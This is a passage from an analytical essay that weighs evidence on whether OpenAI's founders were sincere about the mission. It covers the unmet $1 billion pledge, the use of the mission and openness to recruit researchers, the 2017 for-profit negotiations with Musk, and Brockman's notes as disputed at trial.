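But this explanation doesn't fit how OpenAI's leaders behaved once they wanted larger sums. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations if they made a serious effort. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. The funders then still owed more than $950 million on paper. If anyone had believed that money was available, Altman would have had no reason to be so pessimistic. Nobody suggests asking the original funders for the rest in any of the messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

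Musk's departure explains some of the shortfall. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, and made the last of these payments in May 2017. That September, as talks about a for-profit company broke down, he wrote that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". He said that otherwise he was a fool providing free money for their startup. Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs, according to OpenAI. Musk's 2015 email attached no conditions to his promise, but it's understandable that he didn't feel bound to fund people he no longer trusted.

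Musk's departure cannot explain most of the shortfall, though. At $5 million a quarter, he would have needed 50 years to give $1 billion. Paying at that rate until the end of 2019 would have added ten payments totaling $50 million, or 5% of the pledge. He might have given much more as the lab grew, especially if he had been in charge, but that is speculation.

The founders probably chose the figure largely for publicity. Musk gave that reason directly in his email, and on 8 December he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers. His statement "This is real" is evidence that he didn't think he was inventing the money. He was rich enough to cover a large part of it, although most of his wealth was in shares of his companies. But he was trying to persuade two colleagues to publish a number ten times larger than the one they had planned, so he had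 a reason to sound certain. The pledge probably depended on his willingness to pay, which was genuine but vague.

The gap between the money pledged and the money received is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's founders were sincere about the mission. Founders who cared deeply about safe AI and worried about losing researchers to Google would have been tempted to announce a large number, as would founders who cared only about status. Donors could have quarrelled with either group, so both could easily have ended up with this shortfall.

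The $130 million that OpenAI received is better evidence of sincerity than the $1 billion pledge, because announcing the pledge cost the funders nothing. The donors received no shares in return, although they could lower the cost of their gifts by deducting them from their taxable income. OpenAI also raised more than the $100 million that Brockman and Altman had first planned. But donations are mainly evidence of what the donors believed. Karnofsky's decision to fund OpenAI suggests that he took its mission seriously, but it is only indirect evidence that Altman or Brockman did.

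The shortfall casts more doubt on the founders' candour. A researcher who left a secure job after reading the announcement would have believed that OpenAI had far more money behind it than it did. The announcement also said that all nine funders "are donating", but one of them, Brockman, never gave the $100,000 he had told Marissa Mayer he was donating. The founders were willing to overstate their funding when it helped recruitment, so their public statements about the mission need support from their private writing and later actions.

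## Mission as a way to recruit researchers

Musk wanted the billion-dollar headline to impress researchers because OpenAI was competing for them with Google and Facebook. OpenAI couldn't expect to outbid either company for long, but it could offer researchers a mission. Economists have tried to estimate how much pay people will give up for one.

### What a mission is worth to an employer

Someone who cares about an employer's mission gets more out of the job than the pay. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models what happens when such people work for employers whose mission they share. In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses an effort level *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. This effort reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays the worker a bonus *b* for it. Success is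 also worth θ to the worker, where θ is positive if the worker shares the mission and zero otherwise.

The worker does best by choosing *e* = *b* + θ, so caring about the mission has the same effect on effort as a larger bonus. Leaving aside any fixed wage, the employer then earns (*b* + θ)(π − *b*) on average, which is highest when *b* = (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is larger than π. Suppose π is 0.8. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and puts in effort of 0.4. If θ is 0.4, the bonus halves to 0.2 and effort rises by half, to 0.6. This works whether or not the employer cares about the mission, as long as the worker believes that the project will serve it.

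Besley and Ghatak also warned that matching people by mission can make an organisation resistant to change. Staff who took a job because of its purpose are likely to object if that purpose changes.

Scientists seem to accept lower pay for the freedom to do science. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries between scientists could hide the trade-off, since the most able may get both more money and more freedom. In the working-paper version, firms that let their employees publish paid about 25% less on average, and the result held when Stern left out university jobs. The finding is relevant to OpenAI's hiring because OpenAI also promised researchers that they could publish, but scientists may want to publish as much for their careers as for humanity.

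In a field experiment for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List tested the effect of an employer's social purpose more directly. They advertised work to more than 1,100 job seekers through their own company, varying the wage and whether they presented the work as socially useful. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as raising wages by 36%, from $11 to almost $15 an hour, according to WFAE (2019). The people it attracted also analysed more pictures from Google Street View and made fewer mistakes.

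A mission that attracts more applicants may not also lead them to accept less pay. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured the pay people asked for on two online job markets. On one, workers bid 44% less for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility. On the other, the average effect was small, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

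Claims of social responsibility can also backfire. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2020) hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them acted against the firm's interests when it used a social responsibility message. All three experiments involved small jobs, so the percentages probably don't apply to AI researchers choosing between offers of several hundred thousand dollars and a million. But the experiments make it plausible that OpenAI could have gained by advertising its mission even if its founders hadn't believed in it.

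### The founders' emails about hiring

Altman had the idea of a nonprofit before he had recruited anyone. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He thought they could get many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for everyone's benefit, "but the people working on it get startup-like compensation", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The "but" suggests Altman thought good pay would have to make up for the disadvantage of hiring as a nonprofit.

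A month later Altman sent Musk a more detailed plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant in difficult cases, and Altman suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Researchers would get a competitive salary and equity from Altman's Y Combinator (YC). They could become rich without the lab selling anything, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict between their interests and the world's. He added that Musk's public support would help with recruiting. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

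By November Musk had doubts about the structure. He thought combining YC stock with a salary from a nonprofit made people's incentives less clear, and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Meanwhile, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and wanted to mention it in researchers' employment contracts.

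Recruitment became more prominent as the launch approached. On 22 November Brockman wrote that the announcement mainly had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that talked about humanity winning rather than any one company winning, and thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk suggested writing one version of the announcement for the general public and a longer one for recruiting.

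On 8 December Musk drafted an opening for the announcement. In it he admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best researchers. He was asking people to accept the trade that Besley and Ghatak describe. When OpenAI published the announcement three days later, it called the work difficult but did not mention the low pay.

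The founders used pay as well as the mission to keep researchers. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He told Musk that the staff were all motivated by the mission, but proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to show that OpenAI would take care of them. The next day OpenAI gave each member of the founding team an extra $100,000 a year and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

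### Openness as a recruiting tool

At the start of January 2016, an outside correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied on 2 January that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

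This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's leaders publicly committed to openness partly to attract staff. Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was that someone unscrupulous might use published research to build an unsafe AI, so it doesn't show that they planned to abandon the mission.

The founders were partly open about their reservations. In March 2016 a fact checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this seemed best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved it. The draft didn't mention recruitment, however, and other statements were less guarded. OpenAI later told the IRS that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", as ABC News reported. A researcher who read only that statement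 would have had no reason to expect the change Sutskever had already described.

### What early researchers gave up

In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk for advice on pay and listed what rivals were offering. The table compares some of those figures with OpenAI's. Goodfellow's total comes from the charity's 2016 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | Pay or offer at OpenAI | Outcome |
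|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year in total at DeepMind; he thought he could get $300,000 | $275,000 salary plus YC stock | Joined |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year at Facebook (a verbal offer) | $275,000 salary plus YC stock | Joined |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google | $819,862 for 2016, starting in March | Joined, but returned to Google after 11 months |
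| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 bonus | Stayed at Facebook |

Zaremba gave up more than half of what Facebook had offered him, even if he received the founding team's standard stock grant every year. That grant was 0.25% of YC stock, worth about $260,000 at the exchange rate Brockman used. In April 2016 he told Wired, for its article *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, that the enormous counteroffers had put him off. He thought the companies were trying to stop OpenAI as much as to hire him.

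The other three cases are weaker evidence that the mission attracted researchers. Schulman's salary at OpenAI was higher than DeepMind's whole offer. Goodfellow earned more in ten months at OpenAI, including a signing bonus, than his yearly pay at Google, though Google may have offered him more to stay. Tulloch faced a pay cut of more than 60% and didn't join.

OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, about a sixth of its spending that year. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI," he told Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, adding that others had done the same. He probably gave up a lot of money to work there, even though his salary was very high.

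Brockman considered using low pay to test people's commitment. He asked whether he should tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to accept a pay cut. This test resembles Spence's account of education as a signal, because the pay cut would have put off people who cared mainly about money. Musk was more interested in getting the best people and replied, "Let's go higher," because he thought DeepMind would otherwise beat them.

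The mission was also better at attracting researchers than keeping them. By April 2018 Goodfellow had returned to Google, Andrej Karpathy had left for Tesla, and Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues had started a robotics company. Metz noted that OpenAI couldn't offer stock options, as large technology companies usually did. This would have made it easier for rivals to hire its staff, despite the YC stock.

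### What later recruits heard about nonprofit control

After OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it could offer staff its own equity. It still told recruits that a nonprofit was in charge, according to twelve former employees who worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024. In April 2025, they asked a federal court to consider their brief in Musk's lawsuit. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that they called nonprofit control critical to their decision to join and said OpenAI had used it to recruit people worried about AI safety.

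According to the brief, some recruits had turned down Anthropic. Anthropic also had a safety mission, but it was a public benefit corporation with no charity above it. If those recruits chose OpenAI because of its nonprofit, then OpenAI's legal form attracted people whom a mission alone would not have. Their lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote that abandoning the structure would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", NBC San Diego reported.

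One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a declaration attached to the brief. He wrote that OpenAI had used its charter as a smoke screen, "something to attract and retain idealistic talent" that did nothing to restrain the company's growth. He reached this view after OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to disparage it, or lose equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later emerged. Markov concluded that Altman had lied and was probably also lying about the charter.

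Markov then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which might make him a less reliable witness. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won, so he probably meant what he wrote. His inference about motive is weaker, because a lie about exit agreements is evidence of Altman's character but little evidence of why several people had founded a nonprofit years earlier. The twelve former employees are better witnesses to what OpenAI told its recruits, because they heard it themselves.

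The judge refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and didn't help her with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. Her refusal didn't depend on whether the assertions were true. OpenAI responded publicly that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. It added that it planned to adopt the same legal form as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. That was a fair point about their choice of employer, but it didn't address what OpenAI had told them when it hired them.

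### Pay and retention in 2025

In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave the labs a much harder test. Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that Altman was exaggerating, since only a few senior people had received offers of that size and the money wasn't all a signing bonus. Meta soon hired several OpenAI researchers. Dario Amodei said that many of Anthropic's staff had turned Meta down and that he wouldn't raise individual salaries to match its offers. Both chief executives had an interest in making their staff sound loyal.

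Retention figures are more useful than these anecdotes. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, found that 80% of recruits at Anthropic stayed for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction.

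Anthropic kept more of its staff than OpenAI did, as we would expect if they trusted its mission more. But DeepMind kept almost as many as Anthropic, even though it belonged to an ordinary company. This may be partly because some DeepMind staff had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for months. Anthropic was also very small when it hired the people in these figures, and early employees of a fast-growing company have good reasons to stay whatever its mission.

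The most important of those reasons is equity. Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million in Anthropic shares by leaving, and expects their price to rise fivefold. She should turn down $10 million from Meta even if she cares only about money. An outsider might think she had given up $7 million for the mission.

Staff at both labs had reason for such hopes. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to about $500 billion in October, and Anthropic's rose from $61.5 billion in March to $183 billion in September. New shares diluted existing holdings, but many people who refused Meta's offers may well have ended up richer as a result.

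OpenAI's early tax returns listed what its leading researchers earned. Later returns reveal much less, because a separate company, Aestas LLC, oversees employees' and investors' equity (Fortune, 2024). To measure what staff sacrifice for the mission, we would need to know each person's rival offers, the shares they would lose by leaving and what they expected those shares to be worth. Brockman's 2016 email gives some of this information for a few people, but no lab has published anything comparable since.

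Tulloch's later career shows how hard it is to infer a researcher's motives from a refused offer. By 2025 he had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and the Wall Street Journal reported that he had refused a package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. He joined Meta that October. He may have refused at first out of commitment to his new company or because he expected his shares in it to be worth more.

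### Did OpenAI adopt its mission in order to recruit?

Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, gives the best-known version of the recruitment argument in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that OpenAI's mission has become a formula for accumulating power. It unites talented people behind a grand ambition, brings in capital while weakening opposition, and is vague enough for OpenAI's leaders to reinterpret as they like. But Hao allows that the mission may have begun as sincere idealism, so her account is more consistent with a mission that changed over time than with one that was a pretext from the start.

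Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, said in an interview for *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan* that the founders' emails "demonstrate that their reasoning really was driven by recruiting needs". She was arguing that OpenAI shouldn't be free to abandon a purpose that had benefited it in this way, an argument that would hold whatever the founders' motives were.

Spelled out, the argument that recruitment explains the mission goes like this:

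1. OpenAI needed scarce researchers and couldn't outbid Google and Facebook for all of them.
2. Some of those researchers would accept less money to work for a mission they believed in.
3. The founders knew this and advertised the mission and the nonprofit to them.
4. Some researchers joined who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
5. Therefore, the founders adopted the mission and the nonprofit in order to recruit.

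The premises are all plausible. The emails show that the founders worried about rival offers and wrote their announcement with researchers in mind. Zaremba and the former employees are evidence that the mission changed some people's decisions, though we don't know how many. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can foresee a benefit, and even take advantage of it, without it being their reason for acting. A better test is whether the founders would have made the same choices if those choices hadn't helped them hire.

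OpenAI would probably have shared less of its research if openness had not helped it recruit. Sutskever thought it was fine to withhold the science and gave recruitment as the reason to share everything for the time being.

The recruitment explanation is weaker for the nonprofit structure, which hurt recruitment as well as helping it. Founders who wanted only to attract researchers could have set up an ordinary startup and offered them shares that might become enormously valuable. Musk suggested something close to this in November 2015, but the others kept the nonprofit. Altman had proposed the nonprofit six months earlier as a way for the technology to belong to the world. He was writing to Musk, a potential backer, so he may have chosen the idea to please him. That would still be an ulterior motive, but it would have little to do with hiring.

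There is even less evidence that the founders invented the mission itself to attract staff. Before they began hiring, they privately discussed the danger of Google building AI first, and in February 2016 Musk was still telling colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI's own statements leave open whether it chose to be a nonprofit partly to recruit researchers. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI complained that a group of nonprofits and labour leaders had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Elsewhere it has written that "we felt a nonprofit was the right path at the time" but that it later needed more capital. This is consistent with a sincere aim and a structure OpenAI was willing to change, but it doesn't explain why a nonprofit felt right.

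The mission's appearance in OpenAI's job offers is not evidence for or against its founders' sincerity. Sincere founders would have advertised the mission just as eagerly as insincere ones, because they would have wanted colleagues who shared it and would have needed excellent researchers to have any chance of achieving it.

Candour towards recruits says more about a founder's sincerity, because a sincere founder has less reason to hide the limits of a promise from people who are giving up money for it. OpenAI's early record on this is mixed. Brockman told Wired that the lab might stop sharing its research, but the launch announcement greatly overstated its funding.

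Hiring believers is also risky for a founder who doesn't share their beliefs, since they are the most likely to rebel when the company changes course. Several OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic, and the twelve former employees went to court. The risk shrinks once staff have a financial stake in the company's growth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave unless he returned, while they were hoping to sell billions of dollars' worth of equity.

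## The argument that the mission needed investors

Within twenty months of launching OpenAI as a nonprofit, its founders were negotiating to turn it into a company. Their explanation is that the mission became too expensive for donors. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that in early 2017 they began to see that they would need "billions of dollars per year", far more than any of them thought a nonprofit could raise. The argument can be set out as follows:

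1. To make AGI benefit everyone, OpenAI has to build the most capable AI systems itself.
2. Building them takes computing power that costs billions of dollars.
3. Donors will not give that much.
4. The people who would provide it want a financial return.
5. Therefore, OpenAI needs a for-profit arm to serve its mission.

### What the founders expected to spend

Sutskever made the technical case to Musk in June 2017, telling him that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. University labs could once compete with Google because Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments at once. But researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so he thought a competitive lab needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before.

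On 12 July he estimated that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", according to the emails OpenAI published. In the same message he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was badly wrong. The $10 billion was therefore little more than a guess, though it was the figure the founders had.

OpenAI's immediate needs were much smaller. The 5,000 graphics chips Sutskever wanted would cost at most $18 million, including a year's running costs. In November Brockman put the upper limit for 2018 at $150 million and noted that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." OpenAI raised about $50 million in donations that year, and Altman had said Karnofsky might give $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Together these would have covered Brockman's upper limit, so donors could perhaps have paid for 2018, but the founders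 were worried about the years after that.

OpenAI's later spending supports this argument. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on computing power, compared with $30 million in 2017, according to The Straits Times' *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial*. The $30 million may be closer to OpenAI's whole budget for 2017, since its tax return shows total spending of $28.7 million. Some of today's computing power serves ChatGPT's customers, whom a research charity might never have had. Even so, a lab that wanted to keep up with Google would need billions.

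### The alternatives to investors

The founders briefly tried to raise more donations. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people they had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. According to Brockman's notes, Musk had complained that he had provided 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He had also predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion.

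Musk could have proved himself wrong by providing the money himself. He had once promised to cover whatever the other funders didn't provide, and Brockman wondered why he wouldn't pay if he really thought AGI would change everything. Zilis answered that Musk wasn't going to give up on Mars. The third premise is therefore probably true, but partly because of how Musk chose to spend his money.

Government money was another possibility. Sutskever compared AI to physics, which can't advance without particle accelerators, and governments usually pay for those. On 21 July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a plan with three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "government project (when: ??)". He seems to have expected a government to take over eventually, but nobody in the published emails suggests asking one for money sooner. The founders had reasons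 to avoid public funding, which might have been slow or made the lab answerable to the military, but they can't claim they found it unavailable.

They could also have gone more slowly. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If he was right and prices stayed level, an experiment that cost $1 billion in 2018 would cost $100 million in 2019 and $10 million in 2020. A charity could have waited until it could afford the experiment. The founders needed billions largely because they had decided to race Google, which they believed would otherwise get there first.

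The argument therefore depends mainly on its first premise. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. It could have stayed small and concentrated on safety research and advising governments, both of which Brockman considered important. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to build AGI itself for the chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Someone who thinks the first lab to reach AGI will have enormous power, and doesn't trust Google with that power, has a good reason to compete. But a well-funded competitor also gives Google a reason to work faster.

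Karpathy, by then at Tesla, saw a different problem with staying small. He wrote in January 2018 that a lab that couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research might be helping Google for free. But a lab could also avoid this by staying small and publishing less.

The fourth premise is mostly true, but investors don't always insist on unlimited returns. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest in OpenAI with their returns capped at 50 times their money, apparently because they wanted access to its work. OpenAI adopted a version of this cap in 2019.

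Even if all four premises are true, they justify only the returns that outside investors require. They don't show that the founders needed shares themselves, or that any founder needed control. The argument also leaves out how investors might harm the mission. Karpathy warned that building a product would take attention away from research, and that investors might push the lab in the wrong direction.

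### The negotiations of 2017

The idea of a for-profit came from more than one founder. On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever sent his estimate, Brockman met Musk to discuss merging with Cerebras, a chip startup. Brockman told Zilis afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

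Altman seems to have suggested the legal form. Musk said on a call in September that he had "never even heard of a B-corp until sam brought it up", according to the notes OpenAI published. On the same call Sutskever proposed a new company "beholden to the mission". Musk liked the idea and wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form".

They fell out over who would own and run the company. Brockman initially favored an equal split, while Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and to be chief executive. Altman also wanted to be chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute as a power struggle.

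Brockman later testified that Musk wanted full control partly to raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. When the others showed him a proposed division of the shares, Musk said "I decline," picked up a painting Sutskever had made for him and walked out, according to Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'*. Brockman told the jury he thought Musk was about to hit him, The Straits Times reported. Brockman was describing an opponent in a lawsuit, so the details need some caution, but Musk's own emails confirm that he wanted control.

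On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to as many as 16 members, reducing his share of the votes to a quarter. However, all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new member, so any two of Musk's appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept him in control. Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

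Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but they had seen during the negotiations how much control mattered to him. They also objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns didn't fit OpenAI's mission.

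They also had doubts about Altman. They didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. They hadn't objected to Musk's control because they had thought their equity was good enough.

The admission is good evidence because it was private and made Sutskever and Brockman look bad. It fits mixed motives. For several weeks they let the money outweigh their fear of one person controlling AGI, but then they raised the objection, knowing they might lose Musk.

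Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. He said this wasn't an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". The next day Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### Tesla and Musk's departure

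After the talks collapsed, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. Tesla is an ordinary company, so the move would have been a bigger departure from the founding promise than the public benefit corporation he had just registered. According to OpenAI, its staff didn't want to work at Tesla.

OpenAI also considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018, although some of the safety staff were worried. On 31 January he rejected the offering because he thought it would badly damage everyone's credibility. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and the next day he forwarded Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow".

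Musk left the board on 20 February. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he cited a conflict with Tesla's own work on AI. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* attributes his departure to his failure to persuade the others to merge with Tesla or let him lead a for-profit. Both explanations are probably true, since Tesla became a direct competitor for researchers once the others had refused to join it.

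OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that he felt Musk "had abandoned us". But Musk still agreed with the other founders about how much money OpenAI needed. In December 2018 he told them that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Brockman's private notes

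Brockman kept notes during the negotiations, which Fortune (2026) called the most damaging single piece of evidence that OpenAI had lied to Musk. The table gives the main passages, as quoted in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and the two ways of reading them.

| Date | What Brockman wrote | As evidence of bad faith | As deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | He wanted a fortune that a nonprofit couldn't give him | He was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for a company they were all negotiating |
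| 6 November 2017 | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | He knew that their assurances to Musk were false | He was explaining why they shouldn't give Musk a commitment |
| 6 November 2017 | "we weren't honest with him in the end" | He admitted hiding their plans | He was predicting what Musk could fairly say if they went ahead without him |
| 6 November 2017 | "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He knew the plan was wrong | He was giving himself a reason not to do it |
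| Days later | "it would be nice to be making the billions" | Money was the motive | He was still weighing options, and OpenAI needed billions |

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, argued that OpenAI's leaders gave "knowingly false assurances" for "personal self-enrichment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Six weeks later Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". The judge thought Brockman's notes could suggest that he intended to deceive Musk. But she was deciding only whether to hold a trial, and at that stage had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favour.

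OpenAI's defence is based on the commitment Musk was demanding. In early October Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that it would mean giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and promising not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. OpenAI says they refused because they feared that Musk would start a competitor and leave them in a nonprofit that couldn't raise enough money.

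The order of the notes supports OpenAI on the remark about lying. The entry for 6 November seems to begin before a meeting with Musk and end after it. Just after writing that they couldn't say they were committed, Brockman drafted what they would say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape." After the meeting, he recorded telling Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money as a nonprofit. That is much weaker than a promise to remain a nonprofit, and they did go on to raise money as one.

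Brockman's remark about honesty is harder to excuse. OpenAI argues that Musk and his staff knew the others preferred a for-profit, which seems to be true. But Brockman was worried about hiding that they still wanted one "just without him", and nothing OpenAI has published shows that they told Musk this. They probably avoided a direct lie but let him believe something they knew was incomplete.

Brockman and Sutskever might have gained more by lying outright. OpenAI thought Musk might resume his donations if they accepted his conditions, and founders who cared only about money could have accepted, taken the money and broken their word later. But they would also have given up power and the freedom to leave, so their refusal is only modest evidence of honesty. They may also have benefited from staying silent, because Musk paid just under $10 million of OpenAI's rent after he left the board and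 might have refused if he had known what Brockman wanted.

Brockman's question about $1 billion looks less sinister because Musk was negotiating for shares in the same company at the time. It still shows that personal wealth mattered to Brockman. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would damage "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and didn't mention the danger of an AGI dictatorship in that passage. AIChief reports that he testified he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. It also reports his explanation that "steal the non-profit" referred to removing Musk from the board. That explanation is incomplete, because his next sentence was about converting OpenAI to a b-corp without Musk. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

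Brockman's wording is also odd, because donors don't own a charity and it can't be stolen from them. In the extracts that either side has published, he worries about what he owes Musk but not what he owes the other donors or the researchers who had joined a nonprofit.

### A change of means or a change of purpose

The negotiations are awkward for both sides of the later lawsuit. Musk accused the others of abandoning a nonprofit that he had tried to replace, first with a company under his control and then with a division of Tesla. In 2025 the judge noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. He can't plausibly claim that he always considered the nonprofit form essential, though he could still fairly object to the others creating a for-profit without him, or to the particular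 company they built.

OpenAI's leaders can't claim that either. In September 2016 they told the tax authorities that OpenAI had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities. Ten months later Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all doubted that it should remain a nonprofit. The "binding commitment" account doesn't fit any of the four principal founders, because none of them behaved as if the nonprofit structure bound them.

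The founders may have kept the same purpose and changed their minds about how to achieve it, or they may have started to drift away from it. One test is whether the facts changed before the plan did. To some extent they did, because Sutskever explained the need for more computing power weeks before the founders began negotiating. But Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, long before anyone had estimated how much computing power the work would need.

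A better test is whether the founders would have kept the nonprofit if it had been able to raise the money. Brockman came close to answering this on 6 November 2017, when he ranked their options. He put a "b-corp w/ appropriate control structure" first, a "non-profit w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something new third. If lack of capital had been the only problem with the nonprofit, he should have ranked a well-funded one at least as high as the b-corp.

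Brockman may have doubted that even "lots of funding" would be enough. Or he may have wanted shares to offer researchers, since he told Musk almost three months later that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay. He may also have wanted shares for himself. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's public argument leaves out part of why he preferred a company.

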